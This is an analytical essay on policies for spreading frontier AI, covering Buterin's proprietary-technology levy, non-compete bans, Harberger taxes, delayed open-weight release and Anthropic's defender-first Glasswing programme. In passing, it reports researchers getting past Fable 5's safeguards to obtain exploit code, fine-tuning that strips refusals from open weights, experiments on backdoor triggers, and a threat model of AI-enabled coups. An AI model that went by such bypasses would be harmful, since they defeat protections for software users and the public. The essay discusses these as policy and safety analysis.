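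## Buterin's proposal to tax technology that is kept proprietary

In his essay *Balance of power* (December 2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests taxing technology that is kept proprietary, alongside several older ways of spreading technology. Such a tax could push developers to share without ordering them to, because a developer that kept its model to itself would have to pay every year.

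Buterin starts from economies of scale. If a company twice the size of its rival makes exactly twice the progress, it stays twice as large, but if it makes more than twice the progress, its relative lead grows. Suppose a company of size *S* grows by *S*²/100 a year. After two years, one that starts at 20 reaches 29.8 and one that starts at 10 reaches 12.2, so the larger company is 2.4 times the size of the smaller.

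Diffusion works against this, but Buterin thinks modern products have weakened it by spreading the ability to use a technology without the ability to modify or control it. Hosted AI models are an extreme case. He concludes that governments should "mandate more diffusion". The argument applies to phones and tractors as much as to AI, and doesn't depend on AI doing its own research. But scale hasn't been decisive in AI so far, since Anthropic caught up with OpenAI while it was the smaller company.

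### Standards, transfer rules and copyleft

Standards are the mildest of Buterin's tools. The European Union requires phone makers to use the same charging port, and it could similarly require AI providers to accept requests in one format or let customers take their chat history elsewhere. This would help people who are stuck with the assistant on their phone, but it wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

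Under technology-transfer rules, a foreign company may enter a market only if it shares its technology with local firms. China, for example, long required foreign carmakers to work through joint ventures with Chinese partners. A leading AI developer will hand over weights worth billions only if access to the market is worth more, so the rule's strength depends on the market's value. The rule also helps only the firms of the country that imposes it, which may be what that country wants.

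Copyleft licences let anyone use and modify a work if they share their own versions on the same terms. Buterin used to prefer permissive licences, which have no such condition. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies* reports that he changed his mind in July 2025, as open source became more competitive and concentrated. Copyleft could stop a leader from absorbing its followers' open work and giving nothing back. It can't force the leader to share a model it trained from scratch, and many copyleft licences apply only to software that a company distributes, so the leader could keep its changes private by running a modified version on its own servers. Copyleft also relies on copyright, which may not cover model weights.

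### Letting staff take their knowledge elsewhere

A ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining or starting a rival for some time after they leave, is the instrument with the best evidence. Reinmuth and Rockall studied what happened when US states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. After a typical increase in enforceability, corporate patenting fell by about 14% within five years, and by 32% in young fields such as software. The share of inventors changing employers fell by 31%. Companies also cited their own patents more and other firms' patents less, which suggests that employees had been spreading ideas when they changed jobs.

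Smith (2026) interviewed the two economists in *Noncompetes and the spread of ideas* about their method, which uses 26 changes in state law between 1991 and 2016. One was a 2004 Ohio ruling that let employers demand a non-compete from existing staff in return only for continued employment. Patenting in Ohio then fell relative to a weighted mix of states whose laws hadn't changed. Patents are a poor measure of innovation in an industry that relies on secrecy, as AI does, but the productivity of listed companies also fell, by about 6%.

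Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that stricter enforcement of non-competes raised companies' research spending but reduced the number of patents they produced. The rise in spending supports part of the usual defence of non-competes, that companies will invest more in research if their staff can't take the results to a competitor. But the extra money apparently didn't make up for what companies no longer learned from each other. Starr (2026), in *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses*, a review of the research, adds that less restrictive contract terms often seem to protect companies well enough.

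Buterin gives the United States as an example of a country banning non-competes, but its ban never took effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the rule in 2024, and a Texas court struck it down that August. The FTC dropped its appeals on 5 September 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and will now bring cases against individual employers.

A national ban on non-competes would change little at most frontier developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California, where such agreements are already void. One of the bills before Congress would exclude AI researchers because it covers only employees who earn less than $100,000, according to *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push to overhaul* (McGreevy, 2026). *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity*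 (Congressman Scott Peters, 2026) describes a broader bill.

Britain has more to gain from a ban on non-competes. Former employees of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, describe non-competes of six months for many people working on Gemini and up to a year for senior researchers, TechSpot reports. Some spend the time at home on full pay. At the newer of METR's two rates, the length of task that models can complete grows nearly elevenfold in a year, so much of what a senior researcher knew on leaving will be out of date by the time a year-long non-compete ends.

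Free movement of staff doesn't necessarily help the companies that are behind. People go where the pay, the chips and the best models are, and a runaway leader would have the most of all three. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022, while OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year.

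A ban on non-competes is still cheap and quick to apply, because courts refuse to enforce the contracts and no agency has to find out which models exist. The weights stay with the lab, since departing researchers still can't legally take files or trade secrets. The ban would be sensible in Britain, but American labs have already kept their leads under one.

### A levy that falls to zero

Buterin's tax would be higher for more proprietary products and zero if the company shared the technology. Interfluidity's *Tax price, not value* justifies this kind of tax by arguing that excluding people from an invention harms them, so the owner should pay for the harm, as a factory might pay for its pollution.

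Suppose the levy is 6% of revenue for a model available only through the developer's servers, and zero for one whose weights and methods are public. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $3 billion a year to keep its model closed. If sharing the model would halve that revenue, the developer would lose $25 billion a year by sharing, so it would pay the levy instead. The rate would have to reach about 50% before sharing made financial sense.

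A company in third place loses less by sharing than the leader does, so a modest tax would lead the followers to open their models first. That could still help, because followers that can build on each other's work may catch up faster than they would separately.

Someone would have to decide how proprietary each product is. A developer might publish its weights but keep the training recipe, or publish a model that it no longer needs. A tax on sales would also miss models kept for internal research. A tax on the computing power that closed models use would cover them.

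The levy has one clear advantage over an order to share, because a developer with a dangerous model can pay and keep it closed. But that developer would pay as much as one that was only protecting its profits. Lawmakers could reduce this penalty by counting access for vetted researchers as sharing.

Buterin also proposes excluding companies that won't share on a reasonable schedule. How well this works depends on what an excluded company would lose. Countries in the chip supply chain could withhold a lot, but a group of countries that only buy AI would mostly cut their own businesses off from the best models.

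### How the Harberger tax works

The economist Arnold Harberger proposed another kind of tax in 1965, to help developing countries raise revenue. Owners declare what their property is worth, pay a percentage of that value each year, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Buterin's *On Radical Markets* (2018) illustrates it with a rate of 2%. At that rate, the owner of a patent declared at $10 million would pay $200,000 a year, and anyone could buy the patent for $10 million. Declaring a lower value reduces the owner's tax, but the owner may then have to sell the patent for less than it is worth.

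Posner and Weyl (2017) explain in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* that owners will declare their true valuation when the tax rate equals the chance each year that a buyer will turn up. If both are 30%, adding $1 to the declared price brings in 30 cents on average and costs 30 cents in tax, so the owner gains nothing by exaggerating.

A rate that high discourages investment. In Posner and Weyl's example, an owner can spend $75,000 to raise an asset's value from $100,000 to $200,000. The tax takes $30,000 of the gain, leaving $70,000, so the owner doesn't invest. At a rate of 10%, the owner keeps $90,000 and goes ahead, but has a reason to declare somewhat more than the asset is worth. Posner and Weyl cite an estimate that about 2.5% a year is close to the best compromise for many assets. Arpitrage's *A Harberger Tax on Patents* quotes their suggestion that patents also have longer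 terms to compensate for the tax. A longer term would be worth little to the owner of a model that will be obsolete in two years.

### Why a leader could afford to keep its weights

Because weights can be copied, the proposal's effect depends on what the buyer gets. If the buyer takes over all the rights, the lead passes to the buyer and is not shared. In the version Buterin described in 2024, according to DL News, anyone who pays the declared amount may use the patent or copyright without permission. Applied to weights, this would give a rival a copy and let the developer keep its own, so the technology would spread.

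A rival will seldom find the copy worth buying at the declared price. Suppose a leader would earn $10 billion from a model over its one-year useful life, but competition would reduce that to $4 billion each if one rival also had it. The rival would pay at most $4 billion for a copy, while sharing the model would cost the leader $6 billion. The leader could declare a value of $4.1 billion and pay about $100 million in tax at 2.5%, and no rival would buy a copy. Even at a rate of 50%, the leader would pay about $2 billion and keep the model to itself.

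The tax works better when the buyer isn't a competitor, as with the companies outside the telephone industry that used Bell's patents. It could also work if a government bought the copy on behalf of customers, who gain from the competition that the leader wants to avoid. Gwern's *Self-Funding Harberger Taxes* proposes something similar for inherited copyrights, investing the revenue from a tax of about 5% a year until it can buy out the owner. If the investments also earned 5%, this would take about 14 years, which is far too long for AI.

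Valuation is also a problem, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. Buterin worried in 2018 that ordinary people are bad at pricing their homes and would be furious to lose one through a mistake. A frontier developer can hire people to value its models, but their value changes quickly. The hypothetical model whose margin falls by 10% a month has $1.5 billion left to earn at launch but only $424 million a year later, so its developer would need to revise its declared value about once a month.

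*Taxing Patents Is Parasitic Policy*, by the advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, opposes a different patent tax and asks who would decide what a patent is worth. Under a Harberger tax, the owner decides. The group's other objections apply better to such a tax: companies might move their patents abroad, and American courts might treat the charge as a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

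### The hostile buyer

The developers of Ethereum's naming system, which gives online accounts readable names, considered a Harberger tax but rejected it because, as Buterin explained in a 2018 essay, often only the rightful owner and scammers want a particular name. MyEtherWallet, a service that helped thousands of people use Ethereum, earned too little to pay tax on a high declared price. A scammer could have bought its name at a low price and tricked its users into sending their money.

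The danger is greater for model weights. A criminal group or a hostile state could pay the declared price and get a model that finds security holes in software. The developer could protect the public only by declaring a higher value than its own business justified, and paying more tax as a result.

The forum post *Highlight* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who suggests that after an unwanted sale the owner may quickly pay 1% of the declared value to get the property back. This works for a house, but an owner of weights would have to use the right before handing over the file, because the buyer could keep a copy. Diode (2019) summarises a version that Buterin presented in 2019, with a three-month wait before a forced sale. Regulators could use those months to check the buyer, but the wait would also add three months to the lead.

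A government could allow only vetted buyers, but there may be just one or two. Posner and Weyl point out that an owner and a sole plausible buyer have a reason to collude. At a 5% rate, a developer that declares $1 billion instead of $10 billion saves $450 million a year, and can pay the buyer part of that not to buy the model. Posner and Weyl consider such deals unstable, since the buyer may be tempted to buy at the low price anyway. But a buyer that values steady payments more than an immediate purchase might stick to the deal.

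The Harberger tax therefore looks like a poor fit for frontier weights. It might do some good with unused patents, where a sale endangers nobody.

### Open defences

Every remedy that succeeds in spreading powerful technology gives it to more people, including some who would misuse it. Buterin therefore proposes building defensive technology and making it open to all, an approach he calls d/acc (defensive acceleration). Cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines protect against a pandemic regardless of who started it, and secure software resists any attacker. If people are well protected, it matters less who has a dangerous tool, and nobody has to trust one company or state to guard it.

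This assumes that defence can keep up with attack at a price people can afford. There is some hope of that in software, because a browser's maker can search for security holes with the same model, and at the same cost, as a criminal. But the maker has to find them all. If its search has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 holes, it will find all of them only 12% of the time. Users then have to install the repairs.

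Timing is a harder problem. Someone can copy weights in minutes, while fitting air filters in a country's schools and hospitals takes years. A sharing schedule designed to keep rivals close in capability might therefore release a model with biological skills long before the filters are in place. Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays*, an AI-generated summary of a study group's discussion, raises a related doubt about applying "software thinking" to the physical world. Such a summary is weak evidence, and Buterin's essay seems to have attracted little other published criticism, but the doubt is reasonable.

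Openness can also weaken a defence. If a company that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences published exactly how its screening works, an attacker could test ways around it. Buterin's approach suits vaccines and well-tested encryption better, since they work even if an attacker knows how they are made.

Finally, defences that everyone may use free of charge still need funding. The levy could help provide it even if no leader shared in response, because the developer in the example above would pay $3 billion a year if it stayed closed.

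## Releasing the weights after a delay

Under delayed open release, a developer keeps a model to itself for a time, then lets anyone download it. This reaches far more people than licensing the model to vetted rivals, and the developer receives no fee. The delay could be a fixed number of months, or it could depend on the arrival of a successor, a safety test, or the level that freely available models have already reached. Buterin's levy could also lead to delayed release, because a developer could wait until a model had earned most of its money and then publish the weights to escape the tax.

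### Software licences with an end date

Software companies have used fixed delays for years. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB introduced in 2016, anyone can read and test a program's code from the first day but needs permission for some or all commercial uses. Each version becomes open source on a date the company names, at most four years after publication. Sentry's Functional Source License sets the delay at two years.

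These promises are easy to keep because the company has already handed over the code and can't stop a restriction from lapsing on the set date. But a developer that promises to publish weights later still holds the only copy, so it has to publish them itself when the date comes, and it can delay doing so.

### What xAI promised and what it released

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has come closest to a schedule for large models. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*, Musk planned to open each model once the next was complete. The record so far is mixed:

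| Model | First available | Promised date for the weights | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | Within a week of 11 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | After Grok 3 was complete | August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About February 2026 | Apparently not by July 2026 |

xAI released Grok 2's weights six months after launching its successor, Grok 3. The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk said Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that, near the end of those six months, Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open it. In July 2026, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* still listed opening the Grok models among xAI's plans. The only explicit statement that Grok 3 was overdue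 comes from 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, an anonymous summary of a Reddit thread, but it is consistent with Nvidia's wording.

Grok 2 was also of little use to a rival developer. Its licence forbids using it to develop or train other large AI models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. By August 2025 anyone could already download DeepSeek's reasoning model, which was comparable to o1, an OpenAI model newer than Grok 2.

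### Why the best models stay closed

A developer gives up more by publishing a strong model than a weak one. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a developer that chooses how open to make its model before another company adapts it. The developer earns a share of the revenue if the model is closed but only reputation if it is open, though it then no longer pays for the servers. They find that without regulation, developers generally prefer to keep a model closed as its initial performance rises, because a strong model sells well enough without anyone else's improvements.

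Their formulas also suggest that a fine for staying closed could backfire. The payoff from opening a model completely is

*ε* × *a*₁ − *a*₀

where *a*₀ is the model's performance at release, *a*₁ is its performance after the other company improves it, and *ε* is a number between 0 and 1 for the value of a good reputation. The subtracted *a*₀ is the cost of preparing the release, including safety work, which they assume rises with performance. The other company adds at most half a unit. If *a*₀ is 5 and *ε* is 0.5, the payoff is at best 0.5 × 5.5 − 5, or −2.25. Keeping the model off the market pays zero, so if the law demands complete openness, a heavy enough fine makes the developer withdraw the model.

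That result depends on the assumed cost of release, which may be too high, since uploading a file is cheap. But Qiu and colleagues leave out that a real developer could withdraw a model from sale and still use it for research. A duty that applies only to models on sale would therefore encourage a leader to keep its models secret, which the duty is supposed to prevent.

### Choosing what sets the date

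With a fixed delay in months, the capability gap between the newest models and those with released weights widens as progress speeds up. A successor rule avoids this. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, the rule keeps the gap at a factor of two whether a new generation arrives every six months or every two months.

The leader can avoid the rule because it decides what counts as a successor. It can call each new model an update, or keep the real successor for its own researchers.

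A safety test would make the release date depend on how dangerous the model is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to release, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* explains that tiers could mean stricter conditions for more advanced systems and perhaps some weights that only verified users can obtain. Thinking Machines, an American developer that publishes its own models, describes a similar sequence in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Access widens from a few users to the public and then possibly to open weights, but each step requires evidence, and the weights may never be released.

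A release that depends on proof of safety may never come, because nobody can prove that a powerful model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes build weapons of mass destruction. If a law required proof of safety before release, a leader that didn't want to share could report that its tests were inconclusive. An independent body would have to run the tests and decide by a deadline.

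The remaining option is to allow or require release once a model adds little danger beyond that of models people can already download. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk. To assess it for its Inkling models, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, had four outside organisations look for problems, and retrained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

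Allowing a release only if the model adds little to what the best open model can do is a sensible limit on danger. But it does little to help rivals catch up, because they receive a model little better than one they can already download. Small increases can also compound, since each release becomes the baseline for the next. If regulators allow each model to be 5% more capable than the best open one, ten releases in a row raise the baseline by 63%.

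### Small "analog" models

The proposal of October 2025 that would make large labs release small "analog" models avoids much of the danger by never releasing the full model. *Position*, written by four researchers at the AI company Martian, sets out what the developer would have to publish within one to three months of deploying a frontier model:

- the weights of a model with 0.5–5% as many parameters, built in the same way, trained on the same data and then taught to imitate the large one
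- a general description of the training data
- the training scripts, or documentation good enough to reproduce the work
- a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify the model.

For a model with a trillion parameters, the analog would have between 5 and 50 billion.

The proposal's main potential benefit is that researchers could develop safety methods on the small model and apply them to the large one. In one experiment it cites, a team gave small models a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. The team then found a correction in a model with half a billion parameters and transferred it to two larger ones, which cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, corrections found in models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in a model with 8 billion.

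These experiments are encouraging, but the larger models were only about three to eight times the size of the smaller ones, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model. One of the proposal's authors also led the first experiment, so independent tests across a wider range of sizes would be valuable.

*Position* estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including 5,700 hours of chip time for the initial training. That looks too low, because the analog is supposed to learn from the same data as the large model. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 7 × 10²³ calculations. A chip doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second would take about 500,000 hours. At the proposal's hourly price, that would cost about $6 million, which a frontier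 developer could still easily afford.

The small analog model would do little to narrow a lead. A rival might learn something about the leader's data by studying it, and the scripts could reveal useful techniques. But the proposal lets developers keep their training infrastructure, special algorithms and detailed data secret, and it doesn't cover models they never deploy. Its suggested American enforcement tool, the Export Control Reform Act, is also an odd choice, because that law is meant to restrict technology transfers, not to compel publication.

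### The American argument over permission

American officials were debating whether to restrict the release of models while a few researchers were proposing to require it. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which the government would review advanced models before release. At a meeting that month, Reflection AI, an American company that plans to build open models, argued for exempting open models from review based on their capabilities. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, quotes press coverage of the meeting that described Chinese open models as well ahead of the alternatives. If the exemption had covered models up to the level of the Chinese ones, an American company could have published a model that capable without review.

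In July, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that Reflection and others had pitched a new framework for open models, and that officials might still act on their concerns about China. Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thought the most likely action was a ban or an indefinite delay for open models clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. He argued that this would fail unless other countries joined in, because criminals could still download the banned models. He also doubted that hosted models were as secure as their owners implied, because outsiders had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model during its most restricted trial.

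On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They argued that open weights increase competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They acknowledged that a developer loses control of published weights, but wanted policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because it sells chips to whoever runs the models.

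OpenAI's position was less clear. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as warning policymakers about powerful open models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but called for a national framework, which the company hadn't spelled out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the next day that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). OpenAI and Google then signed the letter over the weekend, as Axios' *Big tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports, but Anthropic did not.

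Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. He also disputed the letter's claim about defenders, arguing that someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years.

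Critics didn't accept that this was neutral. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that distillation is a form of learning and that treating it as theft would damage American AI development. Lambert had already accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would amount to banning most Chinese open models. But he and Amodei agreed that an American ban wouldn't keep the models from criminals. They disagree mainly about distillation and what should happen when an open model reaches a dangerous level. As with Buterin's open defences, the letter's case for wide access is stronger for software than for biology.

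In August the administration left open models out of the review. Officials told companies on 4 August that they might add them later, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The framework is secret, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that it explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. It left Chinese models to separate negotiations. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposed a ban but also objected to the exemption, because publishing a model's weights doesn't remove its risks.

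This argument was about whether developers should be allowed to publish their weights. The August decision left that choice to the developer, so a leader can still decline to publish.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published on 23 October, comes closest to proposing a duty to release weights. AI labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, labs that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute complained that American open releases were still voluntary and one-off, which made it hard for other companies to plan around them.

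Like a voluntary deposit, this trade would be constitutionally safer than an order to publish, but a leader could refuse it and keep its weights private. The leader would have good reason to refuse if its lead was worth more than permission to cooperate with the companies trailing it.

### Why release can't be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't add a filter to the copies people have made, cut off anyone who uses them, or shut them down. xAI's *Grok 2* page recorded 9,066 downloads in one month. If someone discovered a serious danger in the model, xAI could delete the page, but it couldn't delete those copies or find out who had passed them on.

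Releasing the weights too early is therefore worse than releasing them too late. A regulator that has waited three months too long can publish the next day, and the public has lost only those months, but an early release can't be reversed and may give criminals the model before hospitals and software companies have prepared. Tests on release day may also understate what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to train it further and connect it to tools. If the deadline is fixed, the regulator should at least be able to postpone release for a stated reason and a limited time.

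Instead of publishing the weights, a developer can offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain the model on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says hosted fine-tuning offers most of the benefits of openness. It is riskier than only letting customers query the model, because retraining can weaken the model's safeguards, but the developer can monitor customers and end their access. A rival using the service would still depend on the leading developer's chips and permission.

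### How long safeguards last

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training doesn't reliably survive once other people hold the weights, because they can retrain the model to comply. Researchers have shown that refusal depends on fairly shallow features of current models, and Thinking Machines says developers can't treat it as a durable safeguard for an open release. Safety tests should therefore measure what a model can do with its refusals removed. When the company tested Inkling this way, the altered models were no more capable in dangerous fields than existing open ones. That result was reassuring about Inkling, but it is little evidence about frontier models because Inkling is not one.

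A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering documents about biological and chemical weapons from its training data. In experiments in 2025, this lowered scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and left unrelated abilities intact. Anthropic also points to research on modular training as a possible way to make open models safer.

It is not settled whether filtering works, because a capable model might infer what the developers removed, or a user might supply it. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much biological knowledge comes from particular experiments, whereas finding a security hole takes the same skills as ordinary programming, and a developer could hardly remove those from a model it sells to programmers.

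A strong open model may also be dangerous before anyone modifies it. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran before releasing the open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On one test of practical biological troubleshooting, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Other leading open models did about as well, so the marginal-risk comparison favoured release. OpenAI still accepted that its model might add some biological capability.

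### What a rival could do with the weights

A delayed release directly helps only developers whose models trail the leader's by more than the delay. Zhang cites an estimate that the best open models are six months to a year behind the closed frontier, so a 12-month rule would matter only if the leader extended its lead. A rival two years behind could then cut the gap to one year on the day of the release.

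A rival would still need chips to run the published weights. Grok 2 takes up about 500 gigabytes and runs on eight large processors, which a small company can rent. But a leading lab might run thousands of copies to do AI research, which would take far more hardware. None of the hosting companies listed on xAI's download page offered Grok 2, so users without suitable hardware couldn't try it through them. Publication would therefore help a well-equipped competitor much more than a university or a start-up.

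Published weights also don't include the training methods and research records that a rival would need to build the next model. A rival with its own methods and records may still find the leader's old model useful as a research assistant, but one without them may remain dependent on the leader's next release.

A shorter delay would help rivals more, but it would cost the developer more than licensing the model would. Once weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to the model, and the Manhattan Institute notes that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The developer would receive no licence fees to offset its losses. The hypothetical $1 billion model whose margin falls by 10% a month would need 11 months of exclusivity to repay its cost, even if no project ever failed. Releasing the weights that late would currently give most rivals almost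 nothing.

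## Defenders first, then everyone: Claude Mythos Preview and a model of when delay helps

A delay before release can help a developer recover its costs, and it can also give defenders time to fix weaknesses before criminals get a model that finds them. A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders use a model before its wider release. Anthropic opened one in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding security holes in software.

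### Who got Mythos Preview, and why

Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine.

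Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely. It also had no safeguards strong enough to stop Mythos Preview from helping an attacker. It therefore gave hosted access to a chosen group and said it did not plan to release the model generally. The group began with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Willison, a developer without access, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

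Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more recipients on 2 June, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. It also conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need tools this good.

A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block requests to find or exploit security holes. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class and still doesn't have access to its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the arrangement continues with the latest versions, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted version.

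### What defenders did with it

In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a little over a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

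Progress was much slower in open-source software, where volunteers make many of the repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. According to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws of all severities by 2 November. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws. Most of the other possible flaws were waiting for a person to check them.

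The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the records on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws. He found that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. He also found that Anthropic's headline count showed 421 fixes, but its detailed ledger showed 202. The counts are therefore rough, but both show that finding flaws had become far easier than fixing them.

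Open-source maintainers may need other help more than they need a better model. In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's public Opus 4.7 model to check their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November with help from Mythos Preview and other models. Anthropic says this is because a company can repair its own code directly, whereas an open-source repair usually has to go through a volunteer.

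### The order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered its foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

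Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several flaws and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same tasks. If so, the order only kept from adversaries what they could get elsewhere, but this is the company's own account of a dispute in which it had a lot at stake.

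On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when the controls ended.

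A foreign water company checking its software with Mythos 5 could therefore have lost access overnight without doing anything wrong, though the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models. The order would also have stopped a law from making Anthropic serve foreign rivals. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned developers and their customers that they may need to check users' nationality. DW reports that OpenAI was affected too, facing a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

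### Who should choose the defenders

A year before Glasswing, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argued that no small group should have sole access to the most powerful AI capabilities. A few executives or officials who alone controlled AI that outperforms experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy might use it to seize power. The report recommends sharing even dangerous capabilities with several independent institutions, such as auditors, government safety institutes and both the executive and the legislature.

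How widely to share depends on the capability. Forethought would make most strategic abilities broadly available but keep military ones among a few government bodies that oversee each other. Hacking skills should go first to people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military. Several parties should watch how those people use these skills, because someone who finds a flaw could quietly exploit it instead of reporting it. Skill at AI research should go to the developer's employees and to auditors, so that no one can secretly train the next model to be loyal to themselves.

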